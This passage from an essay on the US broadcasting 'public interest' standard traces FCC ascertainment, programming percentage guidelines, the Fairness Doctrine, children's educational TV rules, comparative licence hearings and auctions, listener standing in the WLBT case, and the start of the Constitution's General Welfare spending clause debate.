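Ascertainment let the FCC avoid choosing programmes, and it suited the purpose of the standard because needs vary from place to place. Its weakness was that the survey was only loosely tied to the schedule. Suppose interviews in a factory town reveal widespread worry about polluted drinking water, and the station responds with one fifteen-minute discussion at dawn on Sunday. Its file would contain the interviews, the problem and a relevant programme, so an official could easily conclude that the station had complied. As the FCC specified the interviews more precisely, stations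 could more easily satisfy the requirement with paperwork.

### Percentages

By the 1970s the FCC's staff were handling thousands of licence renewals and had to know which ones they could grant without consulting the commissioners. So the FCC set numerical thresholds, called processing guidelines, and let staff approve applications from stations that met them. If a station fell short, its application went to the full Commission, which could still renew the licence.

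The FCC reorganised its staff's powers in 1973. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nicholas Johnson* praised the effort to tell the public what the staff could decide but objected to significant omissions. It argued that delegation would work only if the staff had clear and precise policies to apply.

For radio, the guideline was 8 per cent non-entertainment programming on AM stations and 6 per cent on FM. For television, under figures adopted in 1976, a station needed 5 per cent local programming, 5 per cent news and public affairs combined, and 10 per cent non-entertainment programming in total, measured between 6 a.m. and midnight. The guidelines also limited advertising, normally to 18 minutes an hour on radio and 16 on television. Kahn traces the advertising limits to the broadcasters' own voluntary codes. In 1963 and 1964 the industry defeated an attempt to turn these limits into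 regulations, but they later became guidelines for the staff.

To meet the percentages, a hypothetical television station broadcasting from 6 a.m. to midnight every day, or 126 hours a week, would need 6.3 hours of local programmes, 6.3 hours of news and public affairs, and 12.6 hours of non-entertainment programmes each week. One programme could count towards all three. These figures ignore advertising breaks.

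| Programme | Local hours | News and public affairs hours | Non-entertainment hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network evening news, weekdays | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Local news at 6 and 11 p.m., weekdays | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Network political interview, Sunday | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local discussion, Sunday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bought-in religious programmes, Sunday | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bought-in instructional films, weekdays at 6 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
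| **Total** | **5.5** | **8.5** | **12.5** |
| **Share of 126 hours** | **4.4%** | **6.7%** | **9.9%** |
| **Guideline** | **5%** | **5%** | **10%** |

The station meets the guideline for news and public affairs but misses the other two. Its manager can fix both by adding one hour of local discussion at 6 a.m. on Saturday. Local programming rises to 6.5 hours (5.2 per cent) and non-entertainment to 13.5 hours (10.7 per cent), so the staff can renew the licence even if hardly anyone watches the new programme. This would have been visible under the Blue Book, which counted evening programmes separately, but the 1976 guidelines gave an hour at 6 a.m. the same weight as an hour in the middle of the evening.

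Radio stations could comply even more easily. Five minutes of news an hour filled 8.3 per cent of the schedule, just enough for an AM station. The announcer could read wire-service copy and report nothing about the town.

The percentages nevertheless did well on three of the five tests. Managers knew what to aim for, stations with the same figures got the same treatment, and anyone with the programme logs could check the calculations. A station could fall short, but this usually led to closer scrutiny rather than the loss of its licence. The main weakness was fidelity to purpose, because the figures measured the quantity of certain programmes but not their quality, audience or relevance to local needs.

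The FCC also considered using numbers to define good service. According to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, it opened an inquiry in February 1971 into whether television programming standards could define the "substantial service" that would help an existing station keep its licence against a challenger. In 1977 it decided against such standards, so although it was willing to use percentages to sort its paperwork, it did not guarantee that a station that met them had served the public well.

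### The Fairness Doctrine

The FCC also developed a separate duty concerning controversial subjects. A 1941 decision had apparently barred stations from broadcasting their owners' opinions. After hearing 49 witnesses, the FCC reversed that position in June 1949 and allowed editorials as part of a balanced treatment of public issues. This policy became known as the Fairness Doctrine.

The doctrine required a station to give a reasonable amount of time to important public issues and a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. The station had to actively seek out opponents rather than wait for them to ask for time. The owner still chose the issues, the speakers and the format. The FCC said it would judge whether the owner had made a reasonable effort and would forgive honest mistakes. The same report condemned slanting the news, which the FCC later handled through a separate policy on news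 distortion.

The fairness doctrine gave station owners a usable procedure without telling them what to think. It was harder for them to judge how much airtime was enough, or when a subject became controversial. For instance, the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette advertisements in 1967, then stopped applying it to ordinary product advertising in 1974.

The balance requirement could also discourage stations from covering controversial issues, since a cautious owner could avoid complaints about balance by avoiding controversy. Doing so violated the first part, but the FCC hardly ever enforced that part. In a rare exception in 1976, the agency found that WHAR, a radio station in West Virginia's coal country, had failed to cover strip mining.

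A dispute in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, tested whether the fairness doctrine was constitutional. In 1964 a radio station there broadcast a preacher, Billy James Hargis, attacking Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the doctrine and the related rules on personal attacks. It reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require a licensee to share its frequency. It also held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. The Court added that it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the amount and quality of coverage.

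In 1987 the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in a case that the Syracuse Peace Council had brought about television advertisements for a nuclear power station. The agency held that the threat of complaints discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, and that the growth of other media had undermined the argument that scarce frequencies justified the doctrine. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 because the FCC could reasonably find the doctrine contrary to the public interest, but the court did not rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

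In the early 1970s the FCC called adherence to the fairness doctrine the "single most important requirement of operation in the public interest". It later found the doctrine contrary to that interest. New facts can justify such a change. Krasnow and Goodman cite research by Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa that found more informational programming on radio after the repeal, which is some evidence that the doctrine had discouraged discussion. But the doctrine also required balance, and the amount of informational programming does not measure how many listeners heard both sides of an issue.

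### Withdrawal

The FCC began to leave more to the market in the late 1970s. Mark Fowler, who became its chairman in 1981, argued that it should defer as far as possible to broadcasters' judgment about how to attract an audience, because competition for listeners served the public interest. On this view, people's listening choices are the best evidence of what the public wants.

The Supreme Court had already accepted a version of this argument in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981). WNCN was a classical music station in New York whose listeners had organised against a proposed switch to rock. An appeals court had required the FCC to review such changes when they threatened a distinctive format. The FCC preferred to leave formats to the market, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice as a reasonable reading of the public interest. The public-interest standard had therefore allowed the Commission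 to demand a well-rounded schedule from each station in 1929 and the FCC to ignore what kind of music a station played in 1981.

Also in 1981, the FCC ended ascertainment, programme logs, the advertising guidelines and the non-entertainment percentages for commercial radio. It acknowledged that this would "remove the illusory comfort of a specific, quantitative guideline". Under the percentages, station owners could count their hours and expect a routine renewal. Listeners had less assurance, because a station could meet the figure with bulletins copied from a wire service.

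The FCC made similar changes for commercial television in 1984. An appeals court later found that the FCC had not adequately explained why it was dropping the limits on advertising in children's programmes, but most of the changes survived. The FCC had also introduced a renewal form so short that people called it the postcard. Stations still had to keep public lists of the issues they had covered, but without full logs, outsiders found it much harder to find out what a station had broadcast over a year.

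Some of the reasons for withdrawing were good. With more stations on the air, one could specialise while others served the rest of the audience, so there was much less reason to require each station to offer everything. Krasnow and Goodman argue that the variety of radio formats grew and that local stations devoted more time to news. But the Advisory Committee found that market forces had not necessarily produced the high-quality, non-commercial programming that Congress and the FCC had hoped for. Stations sell audiences to advertisers, so they have less reason to serve groups that advertisers do not want to reach.

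### Three hours for children

Numerical standards returned in the regulation of children's television. In the Children's Television Act of 1990, Congress limited advertising during children's programmes and told the FCC to consider, at licence renewal, whether a station had served children's educational and informational needs. The Act set no minimum amount of educational programming, and in 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, reported that some stations were claiming cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* as educational.

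The FCC responded in 1996 with a processing guideline. Its staff could approve the children's part of a renewal application if the station averaged three hours a week of "core" programming. A core programme had to have education as a significant purpose, last at least half an hour, and air on a regular weekly schedule between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The station also had to identify it publicly as educational. A station that aired slightly less core programming could still qualify if its other material showed an equivalent commitment.

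The FCC had learned from earlier evasions, so it set time limits to keep stations from hiding the programmes in the middle of the night and required labels so that parents could check stations' claims. Stations also risked heavy penalties. In 2007 the Spanish-language network Univision agreed to pay $24 million after its stations counted soap operas, including one about young twin sisters who swapped places, towards the requirement.

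The label did not guarantee much education. In *Educationally/Insufficient?* (2008), a study for the advocacy group Children Now, Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos rated episodes that commercial stations had labelled as educational. They judged 13 per cent highly educational, 63 per cent moderately so and 23 per cent minimally so. Most of the stations they examined offered only about three hours a week. The guideline had worked better than the statute alone, because stations now found it harder to count cartoons with no educational aim. But many stations aimed only for the minimum and met it with undemanding programmes.

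The FCC loosened the guideline in 2019, reasoning that children now had many other sources of programmes on cable and online. Stations could meet an annual total of 156 hours, still an average of three a week, and could use specials and short programmes for up to 52 of those hours. Programmes could count if they aired from 6 a.m. onwards, instead of 7. Stations could also move some of their regular children's programmes to a secondary digital channel, where fewer children were likely to find them. The FCC also dropped a rule requiring stations with extra digital channels to air more children's programming. These changes made it easier for stations to comply, and to do so while doing little for children.

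### Breadth or definition

Krasnow and Goodman see the phrase's breadth as its great strength. In their account, the FCC regulated closely while there were few stations and relaxed its demands as new sources of information appeared, without needing a new law from Congress each time. They add that public service had by then become part of the industry's culture. Both men had ties to that industry, Goodman as a lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters and Krasnow as its former general counsel, but their argument has force. A law requiring the 1929 idea of a well-rounded schedule would have made little sense in a city with forty radio stations.

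They also concede that vagueness can weaken an agency. Influential members of Congress can always object that a policy was not what they meant by the public interest, and the FCC cannot point to any text that proves them wrong.

Brotman, by contrast, concludes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition. Brookings' summary of his paper, *90 years later, the broadcast public interest standard remains ill-defined*, recounts how courts kept upholding the standard without defining it, while the FCC repeatedly declined to define it. Brotman thinks Congress is best placed to supply a clearer meaning. Until it does, he wants the FCC to publish clear guidelines on how it applies the standard.

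Brotman is right about the wording, but the FCC has published guidelines before. In the late 1970s, a television manager could find out exactly how many hours of local programming would allow FCC staff to renew a station's licence. The FCC withdrew this guidance within a decade, under the same broad power it had used to create it. Krasnow and Goodman consider this freedom an advantage, but it also meant that the public could not count on anything the FCC had promised.

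The children's guideline has lasted longer, probably because Congress had passed a statute on that subject. The FCC could change the hours and the format, but it still had to consider children's educational needs whenever a station sought renewal. This suggests a compromise between the two positions, in which the legislature names a specific duty and the agency sets and revises the numbers. That would have stopped the FCC from abandoning the duty, though stations could still have chosen the least demanding programmes that qualified.

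## How licence decisions built up, and failed to build up, precedent

While the FCC was publishing statements and percentages, it was also choosing between rival applicants for the same frequencies and explaining its choices in written opinions. Such decisions can give content to a vague standard because each can become a precedent, a reasoned decision that later ones must follow or distinguish. The FCC chose new broadcasters this way for almost fifty years and produced a large body of case law, but it never tested whether the applicants it preferred served the public any better.

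### How one decision guides the next

Suppose the FCC refuses a radio licence to the owner of a town's only newspaper. Other applicants learn little from the refusal alone, because the FCC may have objected to the newspaper, the proposed programmes or the owner's character. They learn more if the FCC explains that residents would have depended on one owner for all their local news. Now suppose another newspaper owner applies, in a town with three competing papers. The FCC can follow its earlier decision and refuse, or it can distinguish the new case by explaining that these residents have other sources of news. Later applicants learn from either decision whether competition between local papers makes a difference, and after a dozen such cases a lawyer could tell most newspaper owners, without a hearing, whether they were likely to get a licence.

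Precedent depends on the FCC's duty to follow its earlier decisions or explain why a new case is different. If the FCC could reply that every town is different, applicants would learn no more from a hundred decisions than from one. Randolph (1999), in *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly*, quotes the appeals judge Henry Friendly on this duty. Friendly thought a judge should look for a principle that covers everyone with a similar problem, and should openly revise or overrule a principle that works badly.

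The FCC had a weaker duty than a court to follow precedent. In a 1965 policy statement reproduced by Kahn, it told applicants that it did not have to treat every case as it had treated comparable ones in the past. The more it used this freedom, the less applicants could rely on its earlier decisions.

### The right to a comparison

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later the Ashbacker Radio Corporation asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The two stations would have drowned each other out. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, ordered a hearing on Ashbacker's.

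The FCC had granted a rival's application before hearing Ashbacker's. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Justice Douglas (1945) wrote for the Supreme Court that this had turned Ashbacker's right to a hearing into "an empty thing", because the company would have to dislodge a licensed rival instead of competing for a free frequency. The Court held that when two applications excluded each other, the FCC had to hear both before granting either.

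Frankfurter argued in dissent that the FCC's job was to find out what served the public, not to settle a private dispute, so courts should not impose courtroom procedures that Congress had not required. He assumed that the FCC had compared both applications carefully before choosing Fetzer, but the FCC had published no such comparison. Douglas answered that any finding of urgent public need was "only an inference from what the Commission did".

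The FCC responded to the ruling with the comparative hearing, a trial-like proceeding in which rivals for one licence presented evidence and an examiner recommended a winner. The loser could appeal to the FCC and then to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews FCC licensing decisions. The hearings gave the FCC a steady supply of contested cases, and every loser had a reason to cite earlier decisions that supported its case.

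The D.C. Circuit then made consistency harder. *Comparing the Incomparable*, a 1976 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, recounts the court's 1949 holding in *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* that the FCC had to consider every relevant difference between the applicants, not just a few selected characteristics. This was fair to the applicants in each case, but no two sets of applicants are identical, so the FCC could nearly always find a difference that justified departing from an earlier decision.

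### Eleven factors without weights

*The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings* (Silberberg, 1969) reports that the FCC compared four applicants on eleven factors when it awarded a Boston television channel in 1957. The factors included local residence, civic activity, broadcasting experience, studios, staff, programme plans and ownership of other media. In 1956, a senator had asked how much each factor counted. The FCC's chairman refused to rank them, replying that "the only proper approach is to look to the facts of each case".

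An agency that doesn't rank its factors can justify almost any choice. Suppose one applicant has lived in the city for thirty years and another has run a good station elsewhere. The FCC could prefer the resident this year and the experienced broadcaster next year, and give a true reason each time. Applicants could not tell from the two opinions which quality mattered more.

The hearings also encouraged applicants to exaggerate. In 35 contests between 1952 and 1965, the winners promised on average to fill 31.5 per cent of their airtime with local live programmes. According to their later renewal applications, they delivered 11.8 per cent. *Comparing the Incomparable* attributes the gap to the FCC's reluctance to take licences away from stations that broke their promises.

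In a 1962 lecture at Harvard, Friendly complained that the agencies had not developed standards definite enough for people to predict their decisions or understand the reasons for them. He had dealt with the agencies for years as general counsel of Pan American World Airways. He generally wanted them to define their standards better, but Randolph, his former law clerk, notes that Friendly singled out comparative licensing as an area where rational standards might be impossible and an auction might be preferable. Fuller had reached a similar doubt on different grounds, calling these contests polycentric.

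### The 1965 statement

In July 1965 the FCC tried to bring some order to its licence decisions by issuing a policy statement. It named two main goals, "the best practicable service to the public" and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media, and explained how much weight it would give the main factors.

| Factor | What the FCC compared | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Other media interests | Newspapers, stations and other outlets, especially in the same community | Primary |
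| Owners' work at the station | Full-time management by owners, with extra credit for local residence and a little for experience | Substantial |
| Proposed programmes | Only large differences that showed a superior devotion to public service | Usually none, because the FCC did not normally take evidence on them |
| Past broadcasting record | Only unusually good or unusually poor service | Substantial when it counted at all |

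In a 1971 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge J. Skelly Wright described these criteria as the product of a series of hearing decisions. To that extent, precedent had worked, because the FCC had learned from twenty years of cases which qualities kept coming up and which were easy to fake. It largely stopped comparing promises about programmes and looked at who the owners were and what else they owned.

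The FCC expected only modest results, warning that comparative hearings did not lend themselves to "the clear making of precedent" because applicants differed in almost endless ways and new commissioners might hold different views. Two commissioners dissented even from this statement because they thought it took away too much flexibility.

### A radio station for Lorain

The criteria could settle some contests, as they did in Lorain, Ohio. In 1966 the FCC ordered a hearing on three applications for a new AM station there. All three applicants were qualified, and Allied Broadcasting had a slight advantage on service. But the Koury brothers, who held 72 per cent of Allied's stock, also owned a third of the company with the town's only cable television franchise. The publisher of the town's only daily newspaper owned the rest. The company had not yet built its cable system, but the FCC's review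 board counted the brothers' stake heavily against Allied and awarded the licence to Lorain Community Broadcasting.

Allied appealed, arguing that it could not have known before the hearing that a cable interest would matter in a contest over AM radio. Judge Wilkey (1970) rejected this argument in *Allied Broadcasting, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. The 1965 statement referred to all "other media of mass communications", and the FCC had counted cinemas as a mass medium since the 1950s. Five days before the FCC fixed the issues for the Lorain hearing, its review board had written that joint ownership of cable and television was relevant in a comparative case.

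Allied replied that the earlier cable cases all involved television. The board rejected that distinction too. The policy was meant to give people varied sources of information and to promote competition, and an owner who held both the cable system and a radio station would reduce both, just as an owner of cable and television would. The board was using precedent as it should be used, by applying the reason behind the earlier decisions to new facts. The Kourys offered to sell their local cable interests only after they had lost, but later applicants knew to sell theirs before they applied.

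The decision did less to settle how much weight a cable interest carried. Wilkey held that Allied should have known its owners' cable interest would count, and had only failed to predict how much. But the FCC had described both good service and spreading control of the media among many owners as primary goals, so a lawyer reading the 1965 statement could not have calculated whether a one-third stake in an unbuilt cable system would outweigh slightly better service.

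### Channel 5 in Boston

In 1957 the FCC awarded a Boston channel to WHDH, a company whose parent published the *Boston Herald-Traveler*. The dispute over the channel became the longest case in the FCC's history up to that time. The award was hard to reconcile with a principle that Wayne Coy, a former FCC chairman, had stated some years earlier. Broadcasting Telecasting (1954), a trade magazine, quoted him as saying that the FCC would prefer applicants without newspapers or other stations unless there were overriding considerations.

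The FCC reopened the case after it emerged that the president of WHDH had met privately with the FCC's chairman during the first contest. In 1962 it confirmed the award but limited the licence to four months. When WHDH sought renewal, new rivals applied. The examiner recommended that WHDH keep the channel. He relied on two cases, from 1951 and 1963, in which the FCC had preferred a station's proven service to a challenger's promises.

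In January 1969 the FCC gave WHDH's channel to a challenger, Boston Broadcasters. The majority ruled that an average record should count neither for nor against an existing station (*In the Matter of WHDH, Inc*, 1969). WHDH therefore got no credit for its record, and it ranked last of the three qualified applicants on media ownership because it already had an AM station, an FM station and a newspaper in the city. Its owners also had little part in running the station. The FCC therefore took away the licence largely because of a newspaper it had known about when it granted the licence twelve years earlier.

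The majority did address the earlier cases openly, explaining that newcomers could never compete fairly if the existing station started with an advantage. But the FCC had written in 1965 that its new criteria were not meant for renewals, and it now applied them to one. It also marked WHDH down for not asking permission when control passed to a new company president. The examiner had thought this unfair, because no precedent required a company to seek approval before electing an officer.

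Commissioner Rosel Hyde voted against WHDH in 1957 and for it in 1962. In 1969 he abstained, writing that the choice had never become any easier. His record suggests that the accumulated case law gave little help to someone who had been applying it for more than a decade. It does not prove that he was inconsistent, because he attributed his second vote to changed circumstances.

Other broadcasters could not tell whether the decision applied to them. Krasnow and Longley (1978), in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, report that one trade magazine valued the stations at risk in the fifty largest markets at more than $3 billion. Four months after the decision, the FCC explained that WHDH was a special case because the station had never held an ordinary three-year licence. The FCC had overruled its old precedent on renewals, then limited the new one so narrowly that it covered hardly any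 other station. WHDH's parent company gave up the channel in March 1972, and its newspaper closed a few months later.

### Twenty-eight years without evidence

The preference for owners who managed their own stations began in 1947 as a way of choosing between otherwise equal applicants. The FCC saw it as a sign that an applicant would keep its promises and respond to the community. In 1965 it declared the arrangement important in itself, and by the 1980s it was measuring it with a formula:

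score = 10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

The FCC added up the scores of all the owners who planned to work at the station. A lead of 1,250 points was a clear advantage, which local knowledge and experience could not overcome. For example, a sole owner who knew nothing about broadcasting or the town but promised to work 40 hours a week would score 10,000. A rival who had lived there for decades and run other stations, but promised 37 hours, would score 8,556. The newcomer would lead by 1,444 points and would normally win the licence if neither owned other media.

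Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, but did not propose to manage it herself. Her station would have reached 21 per cent more people than the winner's. When she challenged the FCC's preference for owners who would manage their own stations, the agency told her to raise the matter when it next wrote general rules. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992 that the FCC had to answer her challenge because a policy statement, unlike a regulation, is not binding. An agency that applies such a statement must be ready to defend the policy in every case as if it had never issued the statement.

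The FCC then argued that owners who worked at a station had more to lose if it performed badly, took more interest in it and heard more from the public. It also argued that ownership and working hours were objective criteria. Judge Williams (1993), in *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*, rejected each of these arguments. The formula measured voting power rather than money at stake, so one applicant had received full credit for a partner who had paid $10 for a tenth of the business. Absentee owners could also lose their licences, and they too had every reason to watch their stations. It was also unclear why reading listeners' letters should take at least twenty hours a week, the minimum for any credit.

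The claim that licence decisions were objective was no stronger. In 1982 the FCC's review board counted a community affairs director as a manager, but in 1988 it refused to count someone in a similar post because that person would not set policy. The board did not mention its earlier decision or explain why it did not apply, even though the classification could decide who won a station.

The FCC's lack of evidence damaged its case most. An owner could stop managing the station after a year, or sell it to someone who would never visit it, and the FCC did not keep track. Bechtel asked the FCC to name a single winner who had kept to the arrangement for any length of time, and it named none. Williams accepted that courts should normally respect an agency's predictions, but 28 years had passed since the FCC made these. The FCC had not produced "a shred of supporting evidence", so the court struck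 down the preference as arbitrary.

Williams doubted that any formula would have done much better. People who can spot a successful business in advance are rare, which is why investors pay them so well. Once an agency publishes a list of traits that predict success, applicants adopt them, and the traits stop predicting anything. If commissioners relied on intuition instead, they would invite corruption. This was close to Friendly's view, but it applies more strongly to some criteria than to others. The FCC could establish on the day of a hearing whether an applicant owned the local newspaper, and preventing concentrated ownership was one of its aims. Management by owners was useful only if it led to better service later, so the FCC needed evidence from after the hearing to justify preferring it.

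The ruling soon affected other cases. In *Mazo Radio Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the D.C. Circuit cancelled another FM award that rested partly on the preference, in only a few sentences. The FCC suspended its comparative hearings and did not find a replacement for the criterion.

### Selling the licences

Congress ended the search in 1997 by requiring the FCC to auction new commercial broadcast licences when applicants competed for them. The economist Ronald Coase had argued for this in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. Licensing was usually justified by the scarcity of frequencies, but Coase answered that land and labour are scarce too, and that society normally allocates them by price. He blamed the confusion of the 1920s on the lack of clear rights to use frequencies. He argued that the government could define and sell those rights, and that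 the owners could then resell them to people who valued them more.

An obvious objection to auctioning licences is that the price measures how much a bidder is willing and able to pay, which is different from how much the public benefits. Suppose one bidder plans a station for wealthy commuters and expects $3 million a year in advertising, while another expects $300,000 from a station for 40,000 poorly paid farmworkers who have no other source of news in their language. The commuters' station will win the auction even if the farmworkers would benefit far more from theirs. Leaving the choice of programmes to the market had the same weakness.

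The objection is sound, but it is a weaker argument for hearings than it seems. A winner could get a station for the cost of lawyers and engineers and sell it a year later for millions of dollars. Licences therefore often went to the highest bidder anyway, and the first owner kept money that an auction would have raised for the public. An auction is also much harder to influence in private than a comparison of eleven unranked factors.

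Congress exempted non-commercial educational stations from bidding. The FCC also kept one of its old criteria, media ownership, as a discount. Under the rules it adopted in 1998, a bidder with no other media interests pays 35 per cent less, so a winning bid of $1 million costs $650,000. The discount fixed how much media ownership counted, so the FCC no longer had to weigh it against anything else.

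Auctions made the choice of broadcaster predictable because regulators no longer had to judge which applicant would serve the public best. The winner still had to meet the public-interest standard, but the auction did nothing to clarify what that standard required.

### Listeners as parties

Precedent built up much more successfully on the question of who could challenge a licence. For decades, the FCC granted standing, the legal right to bring or join a case, to other businesses but not to listeners.

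WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, had drawn complaints about its treatment of Black people since 1955. When its licence came up for renewal in 1964, the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ and others monitored a typical week of its programmes. They reported that the station gave Black people far less airtime than others and was generally disrespectful towards them. The FCC replied that the petitioners had no standing because they had no greater stake than the rest of the public. It considered the complaints anyway and called them serious. But it renewed the licence for one year without a hearing, on condition that the station end its discriminatory programming.

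The petitioners appealed, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in 1966, in an opinion that Kahn reproduces. The court started from *Sanders Brothers* (1940), in which the Supreme Court, besides ruling on competition, let a rival station appeal because it might be the only party with enough interest to expose a bad decision. The rival's role in the appeal was to represent the public, even though its motive was money. In 1943 the Supreme Court extended standing to a station that complained of electrical interference. The FCC had opposed standing in both cases, and it now argued that financial harm and electrical interference were the only possible grounds for it.

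The judges extended the reasoning again, concluding that if a rival could appear because it would help protect the public, responsible representatives of the public should be able to appear too. Courts had already let consumers of coal, electricity and margarine challenge official decisions that affected them. The FCC's rule had also produced odd results, since an electronics manufacturer could challenge a station whose owner competed with it in selling appliances, but the station's own viewers could not.

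The FCC feared that a "host of parties" would clog its hearings. The court thought this unlikely, because few groups could afford to take part. It also doubted that the FCC could protect viewers on its own, because the agency admitted it could not monitor thousands of stations. Rival broadcasters were not a reliable substitute either, since they might prefer a weak competitor or hope for the same leniency when their own licences expired.

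The FCC held the court-ordered hearing and renewed WLBT's licence again. In 1969 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision too. It found that the examiner had wrongly treated the viewers as plaintiffs who had to prove their accusations, even though the station was responsible for showing that it deserved renewal. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, because the side with the burden then loses. A station controls its own logs and recordings, while viewers can only report what they saw. The court cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants for the channel.

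The WLBT decisions gave other station owners a clear example of conduct for which they could lose a licence, and gave viewers a way to bring such conduct to the FCC's attention. The decisions did not settle how much coverage a station owed to each part of its audience.

### The renewal expectancy

An existing station had a strong advantage over new challengers. Krasnow and Longley report that from 1952 to 1969 the FCC decided only one contest between an existing station and a rival applicant. The station won, mainly on its past record. The number of contests is not evidence of how many stations deserved to lose, because few rivals would pay for a long hearing they expected to lose.

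After the WHDH decision, and under pressure from broadcasters and Congress, the FCC tried to restore incumbents' old protection. Its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970) virtually guaranteed renewal to any station whose programmes had served its area substantially and without serious deficiencies. The D.C. Circuit struck down the policy in 1971 because it denied qualified challengers the full hearing that the *Ashbacker* decision required.

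The FCC went back to deciding case by case, and according to Kahn it consistently favoured existing stations. In *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit let the FCC renew a Los Angeles station's licence even though the FCC regarded the station and its challenger as "essentially equally poor contenders". The FCC eventually linked the advantage for existing stations, called a renewal expectancy, to performance. It graded past service as superior, substantial or minimal, and gave more credit for better service. The D.C. Circuit accepted this renewal expectancy in 1982.

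There is a good argument for favouring existing stations at renewal. Listeners have heard what an existing station provides, whereas a challenger offers only promises, and the winners of earlier contests had delivered barely a third of the local programmes they promised. Owners may also invest more if they expect to keep their licences. The argument is much weaker for a poor station, which has little reason to improve if it expects renewal anyway. The grades were meant to address this, but they helped only if the FCC was willing to call a station's service minimal.

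Congress ended these contests in 1996. If a station has served the public interest and avoided serious violations, the FCC must now renew its licence without considering whether someone else would do better. Viewers can still object, but they have to show that the station itself has failed.

### What precedent needs

Decisions build up into a workable standard only if officials publish their reasons and decide similar questions repeatedly, someone has a motive to point out inconsistencies, and a reviewer can send a bad decision back. Comparative hearings seemed to meet all these conditions. The FCC published long opinions in case after case, the losers were often wealthy and determined, and the D.C. Circuit could overturn the result.

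The preference for owner-managers faced less opposition than it seemed to, because most applicants wanted to win a licence and arranged their businesses to suit the preference instead of attacking it. Wealthy retirees promised to move to small towns in Delaware where they knew nobody. Of the applicants in Selbyville, only Bechtel consistently challenged the preference, and she was the only one who had not claimed credit under it. For years the D.C. Circuit also accepted the FCC's predictions about good management without asking whether they had come true.

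Standing was an easier subject for precedent because the courts had to answer only one fairly narrow question in each case, and could explain their answer by the purpose of allowing appeals at all. In a comparative hearing, the FCC had to weigh many qualities and then guess how the winner would behave for years afterwards. Better opinions would have made its choices more consistent, but to learn whether those choices were good, it would have had to check how the stations turned out.

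## How "general welfare" was left to legislatures and limited at the edges

When the FCC misapplied the public-interest standard, judges could compare its reasons with the statute and send the decision back. They had no such statute to consult when Congress itself spent money. The Constitution lets Congress spend for the "general welfare" but does not define the phrase. The Supreme Court now leaves its meaning almost entirely to Congress, though it limits the conditions Congress can attach to money it offers the states.

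### Madison and Hamilton

Article I, section 8 of the Constitution lists the powers of Congress. The first is the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises" to pay the country's debts and provide for its "common Defence and general Welfare". More specific powers follow, such as regulating interstate commerce, establishing post offices and raising armies.

Few people have read this spending clause as letting Congress pass any law that promotes the general welfare, since that would make the other powers on the list pointless. Justia's *Spending For the General Welfare*, an annotated guide to the clause, quotes Thomas Jefferson's explanation that the general welfare is the purpose for which Congress may use its power to tax. The serious dispute was over what Congress could spend the taxes on.

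James Madison thought Congress could spend money only to carry out its other listed powers. On his reading, it could pay for a post office or a warship but not for a village school. Alexander Hamilton thought it could spend for any purpose that was "general, and not local". According to the National Constitution Center, he wanted the spending to extend "in fact, or by possibility, throughout the Union". The words "by possibility" made this a loose limit, because a canal in one state might carry goods from any other state.

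Each reading seems to make part of the text unnecessary. Brown (2022), in *A Prohibition on Purely Local Purposes*, recounts an objection to Madison's reading by Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice. Story argued that Congress can already spend money on its listed powers, because it may pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying them out, so Madison's reading makes the general welfare phrase redundant.

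Madison made the opposite complaint about Hamilton's version in 1817, when as president he vetoed a bill to fund roads and canals. In his veto message, quoted in Eastman's *Restoring the “General” to the General Welfare Clause* (2001), he warned that a broad reading would make the careful list of powers "nugatory". Limiting the phrase to spending did not reassure him, because Congress could still carry out most important measures by paying for them. This objection is weaker against Hamilton's reading than Story's is against Madison's, because Congress would still need one of its listed powers to give orders. It could pay a farmer to plant trees but could not fine one who refused.

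For well over a century, elected politicians argued about the meaning of "general welfare" with little help from the courts. Jefferson asked for a constitutional amendment to allow federal spending on education, roads and canals. Several later presidents vetoed local projects on constitutional grounds, while the Whigs and then the Republicans generally took a view closer to Hamilton's.

### Paying farmers to grow less

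In 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which taxed companies that processed farm products and paid farmers who agreed to produce less. Teaching American History's *United States v. Butler* reports that farm income rose by about half between 1932 and mid-1935, partly because of the programme. William Butler and others involved with Hoosac Mills, a cotton processor, challenged the tax.

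The Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in 1936. Justice Owen Roberts settled the old argument in Hamilton's favour, writing that Congress's power to spend on public purposes did not depend on its other listed powers. But he struck down the programme because only the states could regulate farm production, and he thought Congress was using the payments to "purchase compliance" with rules it had no power to impose.

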